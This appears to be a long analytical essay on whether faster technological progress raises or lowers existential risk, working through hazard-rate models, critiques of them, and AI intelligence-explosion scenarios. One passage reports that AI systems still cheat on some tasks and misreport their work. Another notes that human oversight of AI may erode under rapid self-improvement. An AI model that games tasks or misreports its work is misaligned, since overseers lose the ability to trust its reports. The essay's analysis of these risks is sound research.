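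This holds as long as $X$ is finite. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, or falls too slowly, $X$ is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A temporary acceleration doesn't change that, but a permanent one might. Suppose the yearly risk is inversely proportional to $A$. If $A$ grows linearly, as $1+t$, the yearly risk falls as $1/(1+t)$ and the total risk is infinite. If $A$ grows as $(1+t)^2$, the total is finite and the world has a chance of avoiding catastrophe. In this model, acceleration sometimes lowers the total risk and never raises it.

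Under permanent stagnation, by contrast, the world stays at one level of technology forever, so catastrophe is certain eventually, although at a risk of 0.001% a year the average wait would be 100,000 years. The theorem also assumes that only technology can change the annual risk, so it would not apply to a world that stopped inventing but lowered its risk by dismantling its nuclear arsenals.

This first model's result follows directly from its assumptions, and nobody in the debate disputes the mathematics. But the model is no reason to think that more advanced technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that anyone who relied on it alone would be speeding up progress out of "blind hope".

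### Why a richer world buys more safety

To replace the blind hope with a reason, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much of the world's income to give up for safety. $A$ now also measures the most that the world could consume at its level of technology. The planner chooses the share $x$ of this that people actually consume, so consumption is $C = Ax$. The remainder pays for things like monitoring sewage for new diseases. It also includes income that the world forgoes when it bans a dangerous process. The hazard rate is

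$$\delta_t = \bar{\delta}\,A_t^{\alpha}\,x_t^{\beta}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | Level of technology, and the most the world could consume | Grows by 2% a year |
| $x$ | Share of that maximum that people consume | The planner's choice |
| $\bar{\delta}$ | A constant that sets the general level of risk | 0.00012 |
| $\alpha$ | How strongly technology raises the risk | 1 |
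| $\beta$ | How strongly giving up consumption lowers the risk | 2 |
| $\gamma$ | How quickly extra consumption loses its value | 1.5 |
| $\rho$ | Rate at which the planner discounts the future | 2% a year |

Each exponent is roughly the percentage change in risk when its variable changes by 1%. With the values in the table, 1% more technology raises the risk by 1%, and consuming 1% less lowers it by about 2%.

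Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that $\alpha$ is positive, which concedes a good deal to pessimists: unless policy changes, progress makes the world more dangerous forever. They also assume that $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. The reason becomes clear if we replace $x$ with $C/A$:

$$\delta = \bar{\delta}\,\frac{C^{\beta}}{A^{\beta-\alpha}}.$$

If people kept their consumption at its present level and put all further progress into safety, $A$ would grow while $C$ stayed fixed, and the risk would fall. If $\beta$ were no larger than $\alpha$, the risk would not fall this way, and the world could become safe only by cutting its consumption to nothing. A last assumption, that $\beta$ is greater than 1, means that each further sacrifice for safety does less good than the one before.

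How much will the planner give up? An extra unit of consumption is worth $C^{-\gamma}$, which shrinks as people get richer. With $\gamma = 1.5$, doubling everyone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth only about a third as much. Giving up 1% of consumption therefore costs 1% of $C \times C^{-\gamma}$, or $C^{1-\gamma}$. In return the risk falls by $\beta$%, which is worth 1% of $\beta\delta v$, where $v$ is the value of humanity's whole future after discounting. A sensible planner keeps making sacrifices until the cost equals the benefit:

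$$C^{1-\gamma} = \beta\,\delta\,v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta = \frac{C^{1-\gamma}}{\beta v}.$$

The rise and fall of risk follows from this equation. At first people are poor, so they value extra consumption highly. There is little risk to remove, and the future they would protect is worth less because it is poorer too. The cost of safety exceeds the benefit even when $x = 1$, so the planner gives up no consumption and risk rises as technology advances. As the world gets richer, the benefit grows and, if $\gamma$ is more than 1, the cost shrinks. Eventually the two become equal, and the equation holds from then on. Because $C$ keeps growing, $\delta$ then has to fall.

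Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting hump the existential risk Kuznets curve. The name comes from the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. Later economists proposed the same pattern for pollution, and the hazard function here closely resembles one Nancy Stokey used for environmental damage in 1998.

Long-run survival is possible only if $\gamma$ is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds less to people's wellbeing than the doubling before it. Consumption alone can then improve life only up to a limit, and people close to that limit have little to gain from running risks. If $\gamma$ is less than 1, each doubling adds more than the last, so the planner is always tempted by further growth, and the yearly risk settles at a level above zero, which makes eventual catastrophe certain. If $\gamma$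 is exactly 1, the yearly risk falls, but only in proportion to $1/t$, which is too slow to keep catastrophe from being certain.

Macroeconomists often use values of $\gamma$ between 1 and 2, so the condition is reasonable. But they estimate $\gamma$ from how people save, work and insure themselves at present incomes. The model applies the same values to decisions about extinction made by people many times richer, and nobody has observed such decisions.

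In this model, the risk eventually falls even if the planner has no special concern for the distant future and uses a discount rate of 2%, which makes wellbeing a century from now count about a seventh as much as wellbeing today. Permanently richer societies behave much like more patient ones. Just expecting faster growth also makes the planner stricter, because there is more to lose.

The model also implies more sacrifice than most advocates of faster progress would expect. With the values in the table, the planner spends nothing on safety until about 2049. By about 2250, the world gives up more than nine-tenths of its potential consumption for safety, although people still consume over seven times as much as they do now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the long wait before any safety spending is unrealistic. The wait results from the simple form of the hazard function, and a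 small change to that function would let spending begin while the risk was still rising, without affecting the long run.

### What a ten-year leap would gain

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worked example starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so the present is roughly year 75. They set today's yearly risk at about 0.1%, the figure the economist Nicholas Stern assumed in his 2007 review of climate change. They choose the starting level of wealth so that people today value a year of life at four times their yearly consumption, which is close to an American estimate of about five. Under these settings, humanity's chance of long-run survival from now on is about 65%. This result depends on inputs they chose partly to make the graph clear, so it is not a forecast.

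They then suppose that technology jumps forward by ten years overnight and afterwards grows at its usual rate. The jump removes the next ten years from the hazard curve. Since the risk would have grown by 2% a year over that time, cumulative risk falls by

$$0.001\int_0^{10} e^{0.02t}\,dt \approx 0.011.$$

The chance of survival is multiplied by $e^{0.011}$, or about 1.011, and so rises from 65% to about 65.7%.

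That is a small reduction in risk for an enormous acceleration. No government could produce ten years of worldwide progress overnight, and a realistic policy might bring progress forward by months. The benefit could also easily be outweighed. If the leap carried a one-off danger of more than about 1.1%, for example because a hurried laboratory released something it didn't understand, it would do more harm than good. For anyone who cares about humanity's entire future, 0.7 percentage points still matters a great deal. But other considerations may change the risk by five or ten points, so an effect of this size can't settle the argument.

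The gain is small because most of the danger lies much further ahead. A survival chance of 65% corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43. With the same settings, the yearly risk peaks at about 0.18% around 2049 and doesn't return to today's level until about 2150. Less than a tenth of the total risk comes before the peak, and skipping ten relatively mild years doesn't shorten the long decline that follows. Permanently doubling the growth rate of technology would help much more. The world would spend half as long at each level of technology, which would at least halve the cumulative risk and raise the chance of survival to about 81% or more. But growth would have to stay doubled for centuries, including a long period in which the planner diverts most of the world's potential consumption to safety.

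The leap also makes the near future more dangerous. The yearly risk immediately rises from 0.1% to about 0.12%, and the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years rises from about 1.1% to 1.3%. With these settings, the cumulative chance of catastrophe stays higher than it would be without the leap for roughly a century, then becomes lower.

A reader called riceissa noticed the same problem in the first draft. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion from November 2019, riceissa wrote that the graphs covered hundreds of years, while people worried about AI usually think in terms of 20 to 100. Over the first 100 years, faster growth seemed to make extinction more likely. In the model, faster growth still lowers the total risk, which is what matters to someone who cares about whether humanity ever goes extinct. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would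 need a different argument for faster growth, because they would be accepting more danger in exchange for more wealth.

The long delay also weakens the evidence for the gain. The gain depends on the world still growing, choosing its policies sensibly and becoming safer in the twenty-second century, while the extra risk comes in the next few decades, which people know a little more about.

### Can money make the world safe?

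The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass. *High Risk, Low Reward* argues that this matters for the whole case for protecting humanity's future, because survival today is enormously valuable only if the time of perils is temporary. If the risk stayed at one in six per century forever, humanity could expect to survive about five more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would add only one century to that figure, because the next century would be just as dangerous.

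According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's model the best argument for such a temporary period, but he thinks it puts the danger in the wrong place. He was responding to the 2020 version. There, society divides its scientists and workers between producing consumption goods and producing safety, and the hazard rate is

$$\delta_t = \bar{\delta}\,C_t^{\varepsilon}\,H_t^{-\beta},$$

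where $C$ is the output of consumption goods, $H$ is the output of safety, and $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ measure how strongly each affects the risk. Thorstad objects that the most worrying risks come from technology and not from consumption. A society that buys fewer cars may well emit less carbon, but it will not forget how to engineer a virus. If consumption isn't the cause, the prospect of richer people moving workers from consumption to safety is much less reassuring.

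Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that the 2024 model is robust to this criticism, and they are largely right. Technology now raises the risk directly, through $A^{\alpha}$, however little people consume. But the new equation still multiplies that danger by $x^{\beta}$, so a large enough sacrifice can bring the risk as close to zero as the planner likes, whatever the technology. This is plausible for pandemics, where money buys vaccines, air filters and early warning. It is less obvious for a weapon that nobody knows how to defend against. Thorstad's criticism therefore still applies in a different form, as a doubt that $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$.

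There is hardly any evidence on that point. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a critique of the 2020 model, argues that there is also little data for estimating the earlier exponents. Their values largely determine whether humanity survives, even if everyone coordinates perfectly and cares fully about the future. Aschenbrenner himself had found that catastrophe was unavoidable for some values.

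The claim that richer societies want more safety has better support. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes that standard economic models predict a growing preference for safety over growth, and that the data seem to support this prediction. Rich countries have stricter rules on food, medicines, air travel and factory work than they had when they were poor. But most of those rules followed accidents that killed a limited number of people. Societies survived these accidents and learned from them, which they could not do after an existential catastrophe.

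Making AI safer may also take time, however much is spent on it. In the planner model, the hazard rate drops as soon as the planner decides to spend more on safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) borrows Trammell and Aschenbrenner's distinction between state and transition risk but treats safety as a stock of knowledge that researchers build up month by month. Slower AI development then has two opposite effects. The world spends longer with each generation of dangerous systems, as in the original model, but researchers also know more about safety by the time the next generation arrives.

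The second effect can be much larger than the first. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI laboratory during the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The chance can fall to 8% if the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops the same systems at the same pace while still using its spare computing power for safety. This holds even if the safety research is considerably less productive than Gan expects. Both results depend on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The 8% therefore deserves no more confidence than Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 65%. But the comparison shows that their conclusion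 depends on safety coming from wealth or technology. If safety comes from years of study, a delay can lower the total risk.

### One planner or many rivals

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, has a more basic objection, which is that the model assumes a single planner sets the world's safety policy, weighing consumption against danger on everyone's behalf. He thinks this assumption leaves out nearly all of the problem. Such a planner would spend nothing on nuclear weapons, because they make the whole world less safe and give nobody more to consume, yet real governments have built tens of thousands of them. A sensible planner would also have learned from the 2003 SARS outbreak and prepared well enough to stop COVID-19 early.

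Governments build nuclear weapons, Shulman's example of dangerous spending, largely because they fear their rivals. Growth would cure such spending if poverty caused it, but getting richer does not remove fear of rivals. The United States is several times richer per person than it was in 1949, yet it is now modernising its nuclear arsenal. Growth makes people keener to survive, but it also gives their governments more money for weapons, and the model has no term for weapons spending.

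The assumption of a single planner matters a great deal. If the world instead consisted of ten equal countries, each paying for safety only to the extent that its own citizens benefit, every country would act as if humanity's future were worth a tenth of its real value. With the settings of the worked case, the risk curve would keep its shape, but the risk wouldn't begin to fall until about 2130. It would peak at around 0.9% a year, and the chance of long-run survival would drop from 65% to roughly 10%. Getting the ten countries to act as one would do far more good than a ten-year leap or any other plausible acceleration.

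The example also shows that Shulman's objection does not automatically favour slowing down. The ten countries neglect safety by a constant factor, and faster growth still lowers the total risk because it shortens the long, dangerous wait. Acceleration becomes harmful if the neglect gets worse as technology advances, or if countries use new technology mainly to threaten one another. A model with one planner cannot be used to predict whether either would happen, because it leaves out rivalry between countries.

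Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that bad policy could weaken or even reverse the link between wealth and safety, and they do not claim that real policy is optimal. They cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend far more on prevention even by ordinary cost-benefit standards. Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the Kuznets curve holds unless a lack of coordination prevents it.

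But Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the burden of proof on those who want to slow down. They say a slowdown reduces the total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. This is too generous to their own side. They introduced the planner to explain why an advanced world would be safe at all. If real governments behave very differently from the planner, that explanation fails, and we are left with the first model, where we can only hope that an advanced world would be safe.

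Even a united world would need to know how dangerous each level of technology is and how much safety each dollar buys. The planner knows both exactly, but real experts differ by large factors even about the chance of a nuclear war, which people have studied for eighty years. A government that badly underestimated a new risk would underspend on it no matter how rich it became.

### How fast is fast enough?

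In the model, the height of the risk peak doesn't change how fast the world should cross it. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a post about Aschenbrenner's popular essay, asks what happens if the world is still well to the left of the peak, where rushing into greater danger would look like a bad idea. But if the world is going to cross the peak anyway, a higher peak is a stronger reason to cross quickly.

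The height does matter to whether the world should cross at all. Suppose the present risk is 0.001% a year and crossing offers only a 1% chance of survival. Stopping would give humanity another 100,000 years on average, while crossing would very probably end its history within a few centuries. Stopping is still the worse choice in the model, because it eventually leads to certain extinction. Many people would reasonably disagree. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that when $\gamma$ is less than 1 and catastrophe is certain either way, faster growth can make it happen much sooner.

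In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner now ask which rate of technological growth minimizes the total risk, rather than whether acceleration lowers it. They argue that earlier economic studies assumed that standing still is safe, which is true only if existing technology poses no danger. They find that when it does pose some, the safest growth rate is usually above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth improves both wealth and the chance of survival.

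This claim is more careful than their 2024 one, which was that concern for survival should typically lead people to favour faster progress. It allows for a speed above which further acceleration makes the world less safe. According to passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the safest rate can be finite if running experiments faster makes them disproportionately dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

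Commentators have drawn bolder conclusions. 2PM maintains that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions" and advises executives to accelerate through disruption. Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article from early 2025, used the previous version to argue that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. It reasoned that if safe AI takes ten steps, the world should take them in five years rather than twenty, to spend less time in danger. This argument overlooks that the result is about all technologies advancing together, and that hurrying a step may make it more dangerous.

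Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their results are no argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth lowers the risk in their model largely by bringing forward strict regulation. They mention Andreessen's manifesto as a text that could be read as opposing any large sacrifice for safety, and say that nothing in their paper supports this view.

A proof that the safest pace of progress is greater than zero cannot show whether today's pace is above or below it. Neither can the worked example, because it includes only the risk from having dangerous technology, not the risk from introducing it.

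## When does speed itself add to the risk?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in July 1945, proved them right. If they had been wrong, the world would have ended whether the test took place in 1945 or in 1955. Hurrying could not have reduced this transition risk, but waiting might have, because the physicists would have had ten more years to check their work.

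Transition risk therefore depends partly on what people invent and partly on how well prepared they are when they invent it. Speed doesn't change what they invent, but it can leave them less prepared.

### Drawing from the urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are useful technologies, grey balls are mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Every ball drawn so far has been white or grey, but nobody can see a ball's colour before drawing it or put it back afterwards. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He thinks humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

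If every invention has the same chance of ending civilisation, the total risk depends on how many inventions people make, however fast they make them. Suppose each of the next 100 big inventions has a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving all of them is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, whether they come once a year for a century or ten times a year for a decade. The speed only changes when the risk comes. This matters to people alive now, who would face a risk of about 10% over the next ten years at the faster pace and about 1% at the slower one.

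In *Life and Growth* (2016), Charles Jones put a similar idea into a growth model that he named after Russian roulette. Each new discovery makes people richer but carries a small, fixed probability of killing everyone. In this model, if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough ($\gamma$ above 1, in the notation of the previous section), a society should pursue discoveries for a while and then stop for good, because people eventually become rich enough that further consumption isn't worth the risk to their lives.

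Jones's model supports stopping progress much better than it supports slowing it down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the pace of progress before the stopping point does not affect the total risk, so a six-month pause would not change it. But stopping is safe in this model only because an invention is harmless once people have survived its arrival, whereas nuclear weapons remain dangerous after they are invented.

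Bostrom thinks the danger of an invention, represented by the colour of a ball in his urn, depends on the world that discovers it. This makes his argument less fatalistic than the urn suggests. Today's world has limited policing, no effective global government and a few people who would destroy it if they could. A nuclear bomb that was easy to make would devastate such a world, but perhaps not one with much stronger institutions. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance on the scale needed to prevent such devastation would be dangerous too. If institutions improve with time, the same invention could be less dangerous in 2060 than in 2030, so the pace of progress would matter.

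### Are two inventions at once worse than two in a row?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner extend their model to cover this possibility. If safety policy stays fixed, the hazard rate becomes

$$\delta_t = \bar{\delta}\,A_t^{\alpha}\,\dot{A}_t^{\zeta},$$

where $\dot{A}$ is again the amount by which technology advances per year. The new exponent, $\zeta$ (zeta), measures how strongly the yearly risk responds to the pace. Dividing by $\dot{A}$, as before, gives the risk that comes with each unit of progress:

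$$\frac{\delta}{\dot{A}} = \bar{\delta}\,A^{\alpha}\,\dot{A}^{\zeta-1}.$$

The table gives the effect of doubling the pace, which halves the time that each unit takes.

| $\zeta$ | Risk per year | Risk per unit of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Halves |
| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Rises by 183% | Rises by 41% |
| 2 | Quadruples | Doubles |

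When $\zeta$ is 0, the pace of progress has no direct effect on the yearly risk, which is the state risk described in the previous section. When $\zeta$ is 1, each invention carries its own risk regardless of timing, as in the urn. When $\zeta$ is above 1, speed itself adds to the total risk, so doing two dangerous experiments in the same year would be worse than doing them in successive years.

Running experiments faster can be better when they share a safeguard. Monitoring sewage for new pathogens protects against every laboratory in a city at once, so ten experiments in one year need no more monitoring than one. Protective equipment doesn't work this way, because each laboratory has to buy its own.

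Shared protection matters a great deal when Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model again includes a planner who spends more on safety when the danger is greater. A brief acceleration then lowers total risk as long as $\zeta$ is below $1 + \beta/(\gamma-1)$. That threshold is 5 with the values from their worked example, so yearly risk would have to grow extremely steeply with speed before slowing down lowered total risk.

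The higher threshold applies only once the planner starts spending on safety, around 2049 in the worked example. Until then the threshold is 1. The higher threshold also depends on protection being shared between experiments, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner say happens less often than their formula implies. They conclude that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

If all risk came from the pace of progress, stopping progress completely would be safest for any $\zeta$ above 0, even where fast growth is safer than slow growth. Stopping would prevent the dangerous inventions that slow growth only delays.

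### The best pace when both kinds of risk exist

The real world has dangerous old technologies and also keeps inventing new ones. Take as a unit of progress what the world now achieves in a year, and let $r$ be the pace, with $r=1$ for today's. Suppose existing technology carries a risk of 0.1% a year. A unit of progress takes $1/r$ years, so this adds $0.1/r$. Suppose also that new technology adds 0.4% per unit at today's pace, and that $\zeta$ is 2, so this part grows in proportion to $r$. The risk per unit of progress, in per cent, is

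$$\frac{0.1}{r} + 0.4\,r.$$

The total is lowest where the two terms are equal, at $r = \sqrt{0.1/0.4} = 0.5$, or half today's pace. If new technology adds only 0.025% instead of 0.4%, the best pace is $\sqrt{0.1/0.025} = 2$, or double today's.

| Pace (today = 1) | Risk per unit if new technology adds 0.4% | Risk per unit if new technology adds 0.025% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50% | 0.41% |
| 0.5 | **0.40%** | 0.21% |
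| 1 | 0.50% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 0.85% | **0.10%** |
| 4 | 1.63% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 4.01% | 0.26% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how someone who wants to slow down and someone who wants to speed up can accept the same formula and disagree only about the sizes of its two terms. Nobody has measured the second term, and the first is also in dispute. If we replace 0.1% with 0.002%, roughly what Ord's estimates imply for the nuclear arsenals and carbon emissions of 2020, the best pace falls to about 7% of today's pace in the first case and 28% in the second case. Counting today's pandemic risk as well would raise both figures.

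Moving at twice or half the best pace raises the risk per unit by only a quarter, but moving at ten times the best pace multiplies it by about five.

### What cannot be hurried

The main reason to think $\zeta$ is above 1 is that some kinds of protection take calendar time. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors linked it to birth defects only in 1961, after it had harmed thousands of children. Pregnancy takes nine months, and doctors need longer to notice a rare pattern. A faster launch in more countries would have harmed more children before anyone knew. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, spared most American families by delaying approval to ask for more evidence.

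Lawmaking is slow too. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those dates, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. If AI had advanced twice as fast, legislators would have been further behind.

Money can shorten some of these delays, but often not by much. In Gan's model of an AI laboratory, each advance in capability carries a fixed risk however quickly it comes, as in the urn, but speed still matters because safety knowledge takes time to build up. This effect requires only that extra computing power be a poor substitute for time. Gan assumes that a laboratory that devotes all its computing power to safety, twenty times the usual share, gains safety knowledge only about 2.7 times as fast. In his scenario, the danger of the final system has to fall by a factor of 57 to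 meet a monthly limit on risk. That takes at least 17 months even with every chip devoted to safety, nearly as long as all of AI development takes at full speed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which acceleration is fatal for this reason. Technology makes the world more dangerous, while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule that nobody can speed up. In their example, the hazard rate is technology, $(1+t)^k$, multiplied by a safety factor, $(1+t)^{-2}$. To put numbers on it, let $t$ count centuries and let the risk start at 0.1% a year, or 0.1 per century. Cumulative risk is then

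$$X = 0.1\int_0^\infty (1+t)^{k-2}\,dt = \frac{0.1}{1-k} \qquad \text{if } k<1.$$

If technology grows slowly, with $k = 0.5$, cumulative risk is 0.2 and the chance of long-run survival is 82%. With $k = 0.9$, the chance of survival drops to 37%. At $k = 1$ or above, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. For $k$ between 1 and 2, the yearly risk still falls forever, so every generation would be safer than the one before, but it falls too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite.

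The example is extreme, because in reality better technology also brings better safety measures. It also requires technology to grow far more slowly than economists usually assume. With exponential growth, no schedule of this form could keep up, and the world would already be doomed. Still, the example shows that acceleration can make things worse. The theorem in favour of speed holds when everything relevant to risk, including laws and safety research, speeds up together, which rarely happens.

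### When AI speeds up its own development

Recursive self-improvement is the most important case of unbalanced acceleration. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord notes that it may speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside AI companies and society's ability to respond.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, claims that AI has been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) gives a more cautious account, describing the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's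 chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

There is good evidence that AI does a growing share of the work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Anthropic also reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March.

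These are a company's figures about itself, and neither measures speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90% of the work, research could go at most ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. The speed therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks that need people. AI systems still cheat on some tasks and misreport their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

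Full automation might lead to an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less. Whether it does depends on two opposing effects. Better AI is like having more and better researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's computing power could run the equivalent of millions of them. But new ideas become harder to find. Economists measure the balance between these effects with a number called the returns to research effort. Progress fades if this number is below 1, continues at the same pace if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1.

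Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put the returns to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If the returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) identifies a second feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

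Training time and limited computing power could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, better software alone cannot produce an explosion. The evidence on this is mixed. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains so far are below the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) puts the chance at 60% or more that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, a view he calls reluctant.

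A faster pace would put some defences further behind than others. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so AI could speed up both. In biology, AI may speed up the design of viruses and vaccines alike, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time. Oversight of AI could weaken as well, because people who no longer do the research lose the chance to notice problems and, eventually, the skill to fix them.

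In the earlier illustration, suppose AI made technology in general advance ten times as fast. If new technology adds 0.4% to the risk at today's pace, the risk per unit of progress would rise from 0.5% to about 4%. If it adds only 0.025%, the risk would still double, from 0.13% to 0.26%, even though a twofold increase in pace would have lowered it. Someone can therefore favour faster progress today and still oppose an intelligence explosion.

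But making AI progress ten times faster would not necessarily make everything else ten times faster. Chan and colleagues point out that scientific experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time, and that AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it became superhuman in general. Both would give society longer to respond. AI might also speed up safety research, which would bring $\zeta$ back down.

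### Should advanced AI come first?

Rushing AI might still be worthwhile if it arrived in time to prevent other disasters. McAleese calls this the reordering strategy. A superintelligent AI that comes first and shares human goals can help the world survive synthetic biology and nanotechnology. If AI comes last, humanity has to survive those technologies without its help and then face the risk from AI as well.

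McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. He estimates that all state risks together add about 0.003% a year. On these numbers, escaping nuclear war or asteroids is no reason to hurry AI development, because a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

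The risks from other new technologies are a more serious reason to hurry AI. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts their combined risk this century at about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. If AI arrives after these technologies and carries a 10% risk, the chance of surviving everything is $0.92 \times 0.90$, or about 83%. If AI arrives first and removes the other risks completely, humanity is more likely to survive as long as hurrying raises the risk from AI to no more than about 17%. If each lost year of alignment research adds one percentage point to the risk from AI, that would justify giving up about seven years of research.

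This is a generous estimate of what hurrying could achieve. It assumes that AI would overtake all the other dangerous technologies and that a well-aligned AI would remove all of their risks. If those risks are spread evenly over the century, a year's delay adds only about 0.1 percentage points of risk, a tenth of the one percentage point McAleese thinks a year of alignment research would gain. His conclusion that another year would probably help is reasonable on his numbers, but it depends heavily on the one-point figure, which he calls very uncertain.

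The strategy also treats AI as a single invention that comes either before or after synthetic biology, when in practice AI arrives in stages. An early stage may help people engineer pathogens before a later stage can stop them. Chan and colleagues warn of models capable in biology arriving before adequate safeguards against misuse. Speeding up AI could then bring forward the danger the strategy was supposed to prevent.

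### What is faster science worth?

The most detailed attempt to weigh the benefits of speed against its dangers also focuses on engineered pandemics. Clancy (2024) wrote *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that wanted to know whether to fund faster science. He estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good, through better health and higher incomes, as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

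He then supposes that science soon makes it much easier to engineer dangerous viruses, and asks how many deaths would cancel the benefits of accelerating science. If there is no danger of civilisation ending, the benefits are cancelled when about 0.15% more of the population dies each year. At today's population that is about 12 million people, well above the average yearly toll of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. The forecasts that Clancy considers most reliable, from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, imply far fewer deaths. Both superforecasters and subject experts are below the break-even rate, although the experts' implied death rate is about 20 times higher than the superforecasters'.

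So ordinary pandemics, even terrible ones, don't overturn the case for faster science, but the risk of extinction can. The experts' implied extinction risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. Clancy finds that, in one version of his model, the experts' estimate would reverse the conclusion for anyone who values humanity's long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' estimate, which he leans towards, simple scaling puts the threshold at 14,000 years or more.

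Even 14,000 years is short by some standards. Someone who expects humanity to survive for as many more years as the genus *Homo* has already existed, and who cares equally about everyone who will live, could oppose acceleration under either set of forecasts. Their view would then depend less on the forecasts than on how much they value the distant future.

Clancy's result also depends on what ends the dangerous period. He imagines that better funding brings forward the tools for making bioweapons, while the defences come from AI companies whose progress the funding does not affect. The dangerous period then begins earlier but ends at the same time, so faster science lengthens it. If the defences come from the same science, they arrive earlier too, and faster science can shorten the dangerous period.

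## How much risk is worth taking to arrive sooner?

The arguments so far have mostly concerned humanity's survival. People alive now also have a personal reason to want advanced AI sooner. About 170,000 of them die every day, mainly of disease and old age, and advanced AI might prevent many of these deaths.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk these people should be willing to take. He thinks building superintelligence is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison some writers make. A person can stay safe by declining to play Russian roulette, but the patient will die of the disease without the operation.

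The comparison depends on whose interests count. Bostrom takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only people who already exist. An impersonal perspective, which he leaves for future work, also counts people who may be born later. Humanity as a whole isn't dying in the way that each person is, because new people replace those who die.

### The 97% test

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in any year. At that rate people would live for another $1/0.0007$, or about 1,400 years, on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy as long as

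$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%.$$

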